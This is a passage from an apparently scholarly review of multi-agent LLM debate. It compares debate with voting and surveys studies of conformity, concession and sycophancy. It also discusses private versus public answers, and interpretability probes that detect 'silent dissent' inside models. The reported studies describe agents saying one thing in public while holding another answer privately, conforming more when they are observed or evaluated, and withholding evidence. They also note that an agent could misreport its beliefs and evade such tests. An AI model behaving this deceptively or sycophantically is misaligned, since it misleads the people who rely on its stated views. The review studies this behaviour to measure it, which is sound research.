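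In their experiments, debate scored higher than voting alone. On sets of questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, a vote among twenty independent answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6%. Four agents with a comparable budget, who debated for three rounds before voting, averaged 74.8%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 58.2% and 60.1%. Most of Qwen's advantage came from 60 questions about morality, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate was ahead by only 0.8 points.

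Zhao and colleagues then tried to bring more correct answers into the discussion. They made copies of a model by adding small random changes to its weights, and picked four that tended to get different questions right. Over five runs, groups chosen this way beat ordinary debate by one to two percentage points on average. Part of any such gain could come from the last step, in which a model judges the candidates after a vote. But that step raised accuracy to only 76.5% when applied to the first answers, compared with 78.5% after three rounds of discussion, so the discussion itself added about two points.

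Another of their experiments is close to the test that the first section proposed for agent C, which was to show it the reasons without the yeses. The researchers took discussions in which the agents had proposed both a right and a wrong answer, and gave one agent either a correct line of reasoning or an equally long wrong one, with every statement of the answer removed. For both models and both sets of questions, the correct reasoning made the agent favour the right answer more than the wrong reasoning did. The smallest average difference was 2.0 in log-odds, which makes the odds of the right answer about seven times higher.

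This is the best evidence in this group of studies that agents can respond to reasons, not only to how many others hold a view. Support from peers also mattered. On GPQA, an original correct reply had about the same effect as two short messages backing the right answer. On the other set, matching the effect of a correct reply took more than three. Three such messages raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 66%, and three messages backing a wrong answer would probably have an effect too.

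Zhao and colleagues say their results don't show that debate is better than voting in general. With the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy didn't rise during debate. On one set of mathematics problems, the OLMo groups' first proposals included correct answers that the first vote missed, but the groups were still less accurate after debate than that vote.

Yoa and colleagues also compared voting and debate on two stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. On three sets of mathematics problems, a vote among seven independent answers beat a debate among three agents in four of the six comparisons, tied once and lost once. The debates used more than twice as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) as the votes.

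They conclude that agents should talk only when talking is likely to help. In their own system, one agent answers first and consults another only if the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer suggest it is unsure. With Gemini on the problem set MATH-500, the system answered 87.2% of the questions correctly, using about 1,100 tokens per question. The vote got 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and the debate got 74.8% with 11,800.

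### Confidence and variety

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the martingale result and change two of the conditions behind it. The first change lets agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and weights each answer by that number. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises each round.

In the earlier example, suppose that agents state a confidence of 8 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, and that an agent hearing them counts these as 0.8 and 0.5 of an answer. If it hears three right answers and two wrong ones, its new belief in the right answer is (3 + 2.4)/(5 + 3.4), or 0.64 instead of 0.6. This advantage disappears if agents state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, as frontier models roughly do on one task described in the section on theorems. Zhu and colleagues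 therefore trained their agents further, rewarding them for well-calibrated confidence and for ending up with the right answer.

Their other change is to start with more varied answers. The model answers ten times, and the debate begins with the five answers that differ most from each other. This raised the share of debates in which at least one first answer was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B. It also discards how often the model gave each answer, so one that came up eight times out of ten may enter the debate as one of several. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debating was tiny, at 0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other.

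With both changes, debate beat a majority vote on all eight test sets for both models, by about 2.5 points on average. Ordinary debate lost to the vote on most of them. The comparison somewhat favours the trained agents, because their training also rewarded correct answers and the baseline vote used agents without that training. But when the researchers trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding confidence, the agents beat the vote in only 8 of 16 comparisons, so confidence probably contributed to the improvement.

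### Larger and smaller models

The balance between consensus and voting may also depend on the model. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether a legal statement follows from one or more given articles of the Japanese Civil Code. Three agents with expert personas either discussed the question for a fixed number of rounds and then voted, or talked until all three agreed. If they hadn't all agreed by the last turn, agreement between two was enough.

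The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Independent vote" means a vote among three answers without any discussion.

| Model | One agent | Independent vote | Discussion, then vote | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 68.5 | 64.5 |

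The two larger models scored higher with consensus than with voting after discussion, and the two smaller models scored lower. Nguyen and colleagues think that stronger models can find the errors in each other's arguments, while weaker ones agree too readily. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from four models, and the differences are two to four points, or about six to eleven questions.

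Larger models also aren't always more able. Working alone, Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet it did better with voting than with consensus, while the larger model did better with consensus. For the strongest model in the table, neither kind of discussion beat a single agent.

The examples of successful debates raise another doubt. In one, a single agent had missed an exception in Article 102 in all three attempts, while the group answered correctly. But the first speaker pointed out the exception in its opening message, and the other two only agreed, so the correct answer may have been due to that agent's persona or to luck. In a failed debate, all three agents gave the right answer about Article 357 in the first round. One of them then objected that the statement contained a qualification missing from the article, and all three switched to the wrong answer.

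Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a split vote can flag an answer that is more likely to be wrong. For models of middling ability, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes only 48%, so an administrator could send the split cases to a lawyer. A procedure that continues until everyone agrees gives no such warning.

### Discussion against revising alone

Agents in a debate get several chances to reconsider, which might help even without other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten agents running the same model. In the debate condition, each agent answered a question, read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning, and revised its answer twice. In the solitary condition, each agent got a similar prompt to revise but saw only its own previous answer.

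In a third condition, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. This controlled for the effect of reading a lot of extra text, though the text was coherent and could have contained useful methods. In all three conditions, the team's answer was the most common answer after the last round.

The teams worked on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and on difficult MMLU questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct team answers. The last two show how often an agent in a debate dropped a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

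| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
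| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Revising alone beat debate in all six cases, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. In five of the six cases, agents did better with reasoning about the wrong problem than with reasoning about the right one.

The percentages of dropped and corrected answers are easy to misread because the first is a share of right answers and the second a share of wrong ones. For Qwen on MMLU, agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and dropped 12.9% of right ones, which Bertalanič and Fortuna describe as a net benefit. But if 60 out of 100 agents start with the right answer, the group drops about 7.7 right answers and corrects about 7.6 wrong ones. These changes nearly cancel out, which is close to what the martingale model predicts.

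For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the same calculation gives about 4 dropped and 7.5 corrected, a net improvement. The other agents may not have caused it, since agents also improved when they revised alone. Ministral on GSM-Hard is the extreme case. Its agents dropped a right answer 70% of the time after reading the others, and after the debate the team scored below the 24.7% that a single agent had scored at the first attempt.

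Debate made most teams more unanimous. With Qwen on MMLU, 90.1% of agents supported the most common answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after solitary revision, but the team was right less often after the debate. Judging the two procedures by their level of agreement would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

In Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team chose it 20.7% of the time. Luck inflates the first kind of figure on multiple-choice questions, because when ten agents choose among four options, at least one will often pick the right answer by chance.

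The set-up put discussion at a disadvantage in one respect, because the researchers saved space by cutting each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words, before showing it to the others. An agent might therefore have seen nine confident answers without the step that would have exposed the mistake. Showing each agent two responses instead of nine didn't help Qwen. On both sets of questions, its debates never did better than having each agent revise its answer alone.

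### Questions without an answer key

None of these experiments used a model close to the best current ones, and they don't settle whether better models gain more from discussion. Zhao and colleagues saw gains with Qwen3-4B and none with the older Qwen2.5-3B, but the strongest model that Nguyen and colleagues tested did best without discussion. The kind of question tested is a more lasting limitation, because every result so far depends on an answer key and a short list of answers that a program can count.

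Voting is hard to apply to tasks that have no list of answers to choose from. Choi and colleagues had agents debate their summaries of news articles, where no two agents produce the same text, so a majority can't form. The scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, barely changed from round to round.

Disputes over values have no answer key. In the closest test in these experiments, agents judged which of two replies people had preferred, which measures only whether agents can predict other people's preferences. Qwen's five agents scored 48.7% by voting immediately and between 46.7% and 50.7% after debating, close to chance.

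## Private answers collected alongside the discussion

To find out whether agents believe the answer their group reached, researchers question each one in private and compare its reply with what it tells the group. An answer key only shows whether the discussion led the group to the right answer.

### Asking where the others can't hear

Researchers ask the agent the private question in a separate call to the model. The call contains the agent's instructions and usually the discussion so far, and may include a promise that nobody else will see the reply. The researchers store the reply and keep it out of the discussion. The agent doesn't see its reply again, so answering can't commit it to a position.

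Private answers collected before the discussion show where each agent started. Those collected after each round show when an agent changed its mind, and the final ones show whether the group believes its own conclusion. When the group is moving towards a claim, such as "the tenant may leave", an agent's private answer and public message can combine in six ways.

| Private answer | Supports the claim aloud | Hedges or avoids it | Rejects it aloud |
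|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | Open agreement | Hidden agreement | Reluctant dissent |
| Rejects the claim | Concession | Silent dissent | Open dissent |

Someone who reads only the transcript knows the column but not the row, which the private answer supplies.

### Going along when dissent is costly

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) used the method on pairs of agents with different roles, such as a junior researcher and a senior colleague. Each pair discussed a choice between two options, such as whether to submit a manuscript early. Each agent stated its choice privately before each of its public messages.

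Without further context, the agent under study made different choices in public and off the record in about 3% of turns. The researchers then gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the other agent, such as an old obligation or a coming evaluation. With such a reason, its choices differed in about 40% of turns, although nothing in the prompt told it to agree. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some off-the-record replies, the agent gave career risk or access to funding as its reason for agreeing in public.

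Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't claim that the off-the-record replies reveal what a model believes, although the results look like concession. A model playing a junior researcher may be writing what such a person would confide to a friend.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for the same gap in larger groups. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a rule, such as a neighbourhood plan to phase out gas-powered leaf blowers. YS gave 16 of them a private objection, for example that the timeline was too short and the cost too high, and made the other four sincere supporters. YS also told the objectors that most people seemed to be in favour, and gave them the goal of fitting in. YS was testing whether this would produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it.

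Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the objectors went along in public. The average was 96% for scenarios about social relationships and 78% for those about politics. The authority behind the rule made little difference. Conformity was highest, at 88%, when only a few peers had casually mentioned the rule.

After two rounds, YS inserted a message from a dissenter who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether nobody else felt the same. This raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. A different message worked better on some models. When the dissenter mentioned having spoken privately with several people who agreed, the share of scenarios with such a rise went from 9% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. It went up only to 36% when the dissenter announced an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed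 the rule, although the poll was more informative and its result was true. Kimi-K2.7 groups didn't shift in any scenario, whatever the dissenter said.

The instructions account for some of this conformity. When YS removed the goal of fitting in and the statement about what others seemed to think, average conformity across models fell from 85% to 72%, with individual models ranging from 52% to 92%. YS overstates this result in concluding that the conformity emerges from the interaction and not from the prompt, because the prompt apparently still described who had endorsed the rule, and YS had told the model that wrote the scenarios to make dissent look socially damaging.

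The scoring is also crude. A program searched each message for words such as "oppose" and "concerns" or "support" and "reasonable", and counted an agent as conforming unless its messages scored as opposed overall. An agent that asked a neutral question therefore counted as conforming. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, human raters found more conformity than the program did (70% against 58%), so the program may not have exaggerated the total. But GPT-4o-mini was the least conformist of the eight models, and the check is weak evidence about the others.

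A more basic weakness is that the objections came from the prompt. YS asked for the agents' own views only before the discussion, when they had little to base a view on except the objection they had just received. The study therefore can't show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. After the discussion, YS asked objectors running on three of the models what share of the group privately opposed the rule. Their average estimates were 66%, 49% and 42%, while the true figure was 80%. These underestimates fit pluralistic ignorance, although the prompt had already told these agents that they were probably in the minority.

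### Believing a claim without repeating it

In *Believed but Not Said*, ten agents with no assigned view discussed a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes* (John Wyndham), for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the ten were instead planted speakers who kept arguing for the same wrong answer. The researchers had chosen questions on which models almost never gave that answer unprompted. After each round, they questioned the other agents privately, and a separate model labelled those agents' private answers and public messages.

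Without planted speakers, 0.6% of the agents ended up with the wrong answer. One planted speaker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three planted speakers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent privately gave the false answer, its public message usually hedged or avoided the claim.

Agents that still held the true answer endorsed the false one in 2.3% of their turns and openly rejected it in 61.9%. In the rest, they mostly hedged or kept quiet, so agents that had begun to doubt the true answer heard less support for it than the group could have given.

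Agents' public messages looked more cautious than their private answers, but little of this gap comes from agents speaking first and changing their minds later in the same round. In 88% of the turns that ended with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round began.

Knowing the facts or being in a group did not reliably keep agents from ending up with the false answer. Two of the six models knew 85% of the facts in one set of questions. With three planted speakers, however, one of these models ended up giving the false answer on 25% of those facts and the other on 80%. With a single planted speaker, 39% of agents in groups of ten ended up with the false answer, compared with 46% of agents that talked to the speaker one-on-one, a difference that could be due to chance.

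The false answer also seemed to spread among the ordinary agents. In any one round, the chance that an agent switched to it was 9% if no other ordinary agent had switched, and 66% if five or more had. Part of this gap may arise because some questions are easier to get wrong than others, and many agents would switch on those anyway.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

YS's agents agreed in public while keeping their assigned objections, whereas agents in *Believed but Not Said* gave up what they knew and mostly didn't mention it. Part of the difference comes from the source of their views. YS's objectors had their private belief written into their instructions, so they could reread it every time they spoke. An agent that remembers from its training who wrote a novel has no such text to reread, and has to weigh its memory against a conversation in which several speakers keep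 naming someone else.

The agents also had different reasons to speak up. YS told the objectors to fit in and gave them a rule backed by respected people. The agents discussing novels had instructions to talk naturally and to agree or disagree. An agent that had come to believe the false answer gained nothing by saying so.

Different scoring rules widen the contrast further. YS counts a neutral message as going along, while *Believed but Not Said* doesn't count it as endorsement. Under a rule like YS's, agents that privately held the true answer would have gone along in about 38% of their turns, instead of 2.3%.

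So the two studies don't contradict each other. Matching private answers still don't prove a genuine consensus. The agents in a group could all come to believe that Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, and say so in public and in private, without having seen any evidence for it.

### How hidden dissent affects the result

Concession and private adoption can also work together. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, calculate when a group can recover if most of its members start out wrong. Their model uses three rates:

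- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often an agent that does so also comes to hold that answer in private.
- γ is the net rate at which dissent that agents do voice leads to corrections.

When only a few members are right, their number grows from round to round if

(1 − c)γ > c·a.

The left side is the gain from dissent that agents voice, and the right side is the loss from dissenters who go along and end up convinced. They are equal when c is at the critical rate c* = γ/(γ + a).

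With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, for example, c* is about 0.55. If the members who are right hide their view 40% of the time, their number grows by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%, per round. If they hide it 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17%. If agents who go along never start to believe what they say, a is zero and c* is 1, so a group could recover from almost any amount of concession.

There is some evidence that endorsing a false answer can lead an agent to believe it. *Believed but Not Said* looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. By the end of the round, 28% of those that endorsed the false answer held it privately, compared with 2% of those that rejected it. This doesn't prove that endorsing the answer changed their minds, since an agent that was already wavering would be more likely to endorse it.

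Mansuri and colleagues estimated the three rates for nine language models by comparing agents' public and private answers in each round. Each agent held clues that the others lacked. The further a group's c lay above its c*, the less its discussion improved on a vote taken beforehand. The same relation appeared on two of three outside problem sets and was unclear on the third. When the researchers forced every agent to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Making agents always state their private answer helped only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private.

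Models conceded less often when instructed to answer honestly and more often when instructed to value cohesion. Switching off reasoning increased the gain from discussion. Models that reasoned before answering conceded less often, but were more likely to move to the majority's answer in private. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that supported other answers. The format may have contributed to this, because agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, and could not add an argument.

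### Why agents go along

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished conforming to be accepted from conforming because other people's answers are evidence. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to do the same for six models with a question that has no right answer, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit and stated that other people preferred the other. The model then voted, by public ballot with names attached in one version and by secret ballot in the other.

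When four people took the other side, four of the six models conformed more often if the ballot was public. The fruit had not changed, so the increase must come from the models' response to being observed. A fifth model, GPT-5.1, barely responded to the public ballot alone, but often conformed when the vote would also count in its performance review. Most of the models also conformed more when the prompt said they would keep working with the same people.

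Evidence also mattered, since five models conformed more when the prompt said that the others had looked at the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Most of the models therefore showed both kinds of influence, and we can't tell from a single vote for the banana which was at work. The results are also less solid than 120 runs per condition would normally make them, because most of the models ran with little or no randomness and would have given nearly the same answer each time.

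Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied which group the other participants belonged to, not who was watching. Twelve open models answered questions after seeing seven participants give the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group.

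Sometimes the groups were "Blue" and "Green", labels unrelated to who was likely to be right. Conformity was still 16.4% towards the model's own colour and 4.2% towards the other. In another version, the groups were model families, and models followed a wrong majority from their own family 16.4% of the time and one from another family 6.9% of the time. If anything, models should follow their own family less, because models from the same family are more likely to share the same mistakes.

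In Asch's experiments, people were far less likely to conform when one ally gave the right answer. For these models, such an ally made no difference if it came from the same group as the majority. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects and cut conformity towards unlabelled participants from 13.3% to 6.7%.

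Another possible motive is sycophancy. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define it for a debater as dropping a correct answer to match the others, and for a judge as backing a polished or confident response without evaluating it independently. They had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (purely echoing others).

Debaters with higher scores were much more likely to abandon correct answers (correlation 0.90). For judges, the correlation between the score and settling on a wrong answer was 0.64. The first correlation is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that had changed their response to match others, so the two measures partly count the same events. Without private answers, we also can't tell from the score whether an agent conceded or sincerely adopted a bad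 answer.

Yao and colleagues also gave the debaters personas, from a "troublemaker" who argues independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. Groups of peacemakers usually did worst. Groups that mixed the two generally did best, though a pair of troublemakers did best when two different models debated commonsense questions. If nobody in a group ever gives way, the group can't use a correct answer that only one member has found.

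### What a private answer shows

The wording of the private question matters. In *Believed but Not Said*, the original question told agents to use both their knowledge and the discussion, so some may have summarised what the group had said. The researchers returned to the saved conversations and asked for the agent's own belief instead. Of the false answers, 86% stayed false and 9% became true. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so the agents weren't simply trying to be consistent with their earlier messages.

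A private answer is also text that the model produces in response to a prompt, so it is more informative if it matches what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two match in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain illness. In a separate context, they asked the same model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide.

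If the probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, its decision shouldn't help predict who is ill once the probability is known. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 40% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If the disease turns out to be more common in the diagnosed group, the model's decision reflected relevant information that its probability left out.

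All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but the failure was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose, and found only one combination that clearly violated this pattern.

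A model that passes both tests behaves like someone who believes the stated probability, which isn't proof that it does. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. (Readings of a model's internal activity, which the next section covers, don't depend on its answers in the same way.)

The same check works after a discussion. A researcher can ask agent C privately whether the tenant may leave and, in another separate call, ask it to advise the tenant. If C privately answers "yes" but advises the tenant to keep paying rent until the end of the year, its private answer is a poor guide to how it will act.

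### A worked test with ten agents

To tell whether a discussion changed an agent's mind, a researcher needs to know how often the agent would have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

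When agents reconsidered alone, 37% changed their answer. Among those that didn't, 29% adopted another agent's answer when they saw only the answers, and a further 15% did so only when they could also read the reasoning. This last group comes closest to having been persuaded, but slightly more of them went from right to wrong (34%) than from wrong to right (30%).

A single run per condition can mislead, because a model may answer differently when it gets the same question again. The test below uses 20 runs for that reason. Suppose ten agents, A to J, discuss the lease, and at the end all ten say that the tenant may leave. The researcher has saved each agent's state along the way and can therefore put the question to it privately under five conditions:

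1. The baseline comes before the discussion.
2. In the second condition, the agent reconsiders alone, without reading any messages.
3. In the private follow-up, the agent has read the whole discussion, and the researcher asks for its own view.
4. In the fresh context, a new copy of the agent gets the lease and the arguments about clauses 4 and 9, but not the names, the verdicts or anything it said itself.
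5. In the reasons-removed control, the agent sees how often each of the others said "yes" or "no", but none of their arguments.

A to D say "yes" nearly every time from the start. The other six say "no" when the discussion begins. The table gives invented figures for how many times out of 20 each of them says "yes".

| Agent | Baseline | Reconsiders alone | Private follow-up | Fresh context | Reasons removed |
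|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 2 | 19 | 18 | 3 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 18 | 17 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| I | 2 | 3 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| J | 8 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

G and H conceded. They told the group that the tenant may leave, but in private they still almost always say "no".

E, F and I all say "yes" in the private follow-up, but the last two columns show that they differ in what changed their answers. The arguments alone are enough to change E's and F's answers, and the verdicts alone are not, so the discussion persuaded them. I's answer changes to "yes" when it sees that the others say "yes", and the argument about clause 9 hardly affects it, so I adopted the group's answer without adopting the reasons for it.

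J would probably have changed its answer without any discussion. It was unsure at the start and usually says "yes" after thinking again. Without the second condition, a researcher might have counted J's change as another success for the discussion.

All ten agents state the conclusion, eight hold it privately, and the arguments changed the minds of two. The group has a stated consensus but not a private one, let alone a genuine one.

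Real figures will often be harder to interpret. If an agent says "yes" 18 times in the fresh context and 17 times with the reasons removed, either the arguments or the verdicts alone would have been enough, and the test can't show which one swayed the agent in the actual discussion. If the agent rarely says "yes" in either condition but does in the follow-up, it may have needed the arguments and the verdicts together.

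The test also doesn't show that E and F were right to change their minds, since clause 9 might not override clause 4. To see how carefully they read the argument, the researcher can run the fresh context again with an argument of the same length that misquotes clause 9. If E still says "yes" 18 times, it was probably responding to being given an argument rather than to the lease.

G and H may now be the most useful members of the group, because the researcher can ask them why they still think the tenant has to stay. If nobody has answered their reason, the IETF would call it an unanswered objection, and the group should reopen the discussion.

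## Measurements inside the models

Agents may misreport their views even in private, so researchers have also examined the numbers a model computes while it writes. Two studies from October 2026 did this with agents that were changing sides. Both found a gap between the agents' statements and these internal measurements, but neither method can yet show whether a particular agent means what it says.

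### Activations, classifiers and lenses

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in one of the small models below, 64 in a larger one). At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

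The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear classifier. A researcher collects activations from cases with known labels, such as turns in which an agent agreed or disagreed. A program then looks for weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high when the agent agreed and low when it disagreed. If the activations were 3, −1 and 2, and the weights were 0.5, 1 and −0.2, the sum would be 1.5 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.1, slightly on the "agree" side.

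A classifier uses whatever separates the labelled groups, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

A lens turns activations into words without needing labels. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to a middle layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. This often gives unreadable results for early layers, because the layers don't all store information in the same format.

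The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference in format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in a middle layer's activations changes those of the final layer, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens reads a list of activations h as

softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

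where W is the model's own final table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model say, either now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, for example, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared under the lens although they were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

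### Reading a premise that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ziang Ni and Peng Zou used the Jacobian lens on agents that had just given in to a majority. They first tried to read each agent's answer, a multiple-choice letter, at the point where the agent stated it. The agent's original letter ranked first for only about 6% of these agents, which might suggest that the majority had really persuaded nearly all the others.

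The experiment included a check in which a coordinator told the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was, so the agent's own letter and its stated letter were known to differ. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because the method couldn't detect this known difference, the 6% figure is uninformative.

In their second design, the researchers look for a premise instead of the answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent has to infer Spain from the church and Madrid from Spain, and nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The agent first answers alone, and the researchers continue only if it is right. Three scripted peers, in the role of Asch's confederates, then all say "Rome". A moderator asks the agent again, and the researchers look for Spain in its activations just before it answers.

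The researchers measured how often the premise was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 128,000 to 262,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A reading of 0 means the two appeared equally often, and a reading of 1 means the premise was always in the top 100 and the unrelated place never was. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting test data.

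The table gives the share of agents that gave in and their average reading. In the "hidden" columns, the answer was replaced with a note that the agent had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Reading, visible | Reading, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
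| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When agents stated the majority's answer, those of three of the four models still clearly represented the original premise with their own answer in view, and those of all four did when it was hidden. Ni and Zou call such an agent a silent dissenter. The logit lens rarely detected the premise in the same layers, and its readings were 0.06 or less when the agents' answers were visible.

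Much of the signal is weak. When the researchers counted only the top 10 tokens, the reading taken with the answer visible fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models.

Hiding the one line of text that showed an agent's earlier answer raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects also held out better after writing down their own answers, but hiding the line had the opposite effect on Llama, so the pattern isn't general. Still, a debate's result can depend on whether agents can see what they said earlier, a detail few people would think to report. In Kaesberg and colleagues' debates, an agent's first answer could drop out of its memory by the fourth round.

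How often agents gave in also depended on which error their peers made. When peers named a wrong country and that country's capital, 8% to 97% of agents gave in, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 24% when peers named the right country but the wrong capital.

The Sagrada Familia example is clear but not typical of the results. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals. Most of the readings come from questions such as which country a person's birth city is in.

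### Why a represented premise is not yet a belief

When the researchers removed the agents' first answers, so that they answered only after hearing their peers, the premise still appeared in agents that gave in, with readings from 0.21 to 0.50. The model had apparently worked out the premise from the question itself, so the premise's presence doesn't show that the model rejected the majority's answer.

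On average, agents that gave in also represented the place behind the peers' answer more than an unrelated one. Ni and Zou didn't test whether the same agent represented both. If it did, the reading wouldn't show which one the agent accepted.

Suppose that in the lease example, agent A has persuaded agent C that clause 9 overrides clause 4. C has to think about clause 4 to follow that argument, so C could agree sincerely and still have clause 4 in its activations.

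A stronger test is whether the original premise can still affect what the agent says. The researchers added the lens direction for that premise to the activations of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama adding the premise's direction had no effect. The researchers chose the best strength for the added direction after seeing the results, so the evidence is suggestive for Qwen3.5-4B and weaker for Qwen3.6-27B.

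A missing premise is even harder to interpret. In another check, a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular wrong answer. The reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, although all these agents had answered correctly when working alone. An agent that is told what to say may not work out its own answer, so a reading near zero doesn't show that it has changed its mind.

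The internal readings didn't make a better voting rule either. In free debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou compared the most common stated answer with the answer the lens favoured for most agents. After the first round of discussion, the stated answers were at least as accurate for all four models. With Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the stated answers were right 78% of the time and the internal readings 70%.

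In the next two rounds, the accuracy of that model's stated answers fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the internal readings stayed between 66% and 69%. Most of the agents that abandoned a correct answer switched to one that no peer had given, so they weren't conforming, and the researchers couldn't explain why they switched.

### A two-state model of agreement

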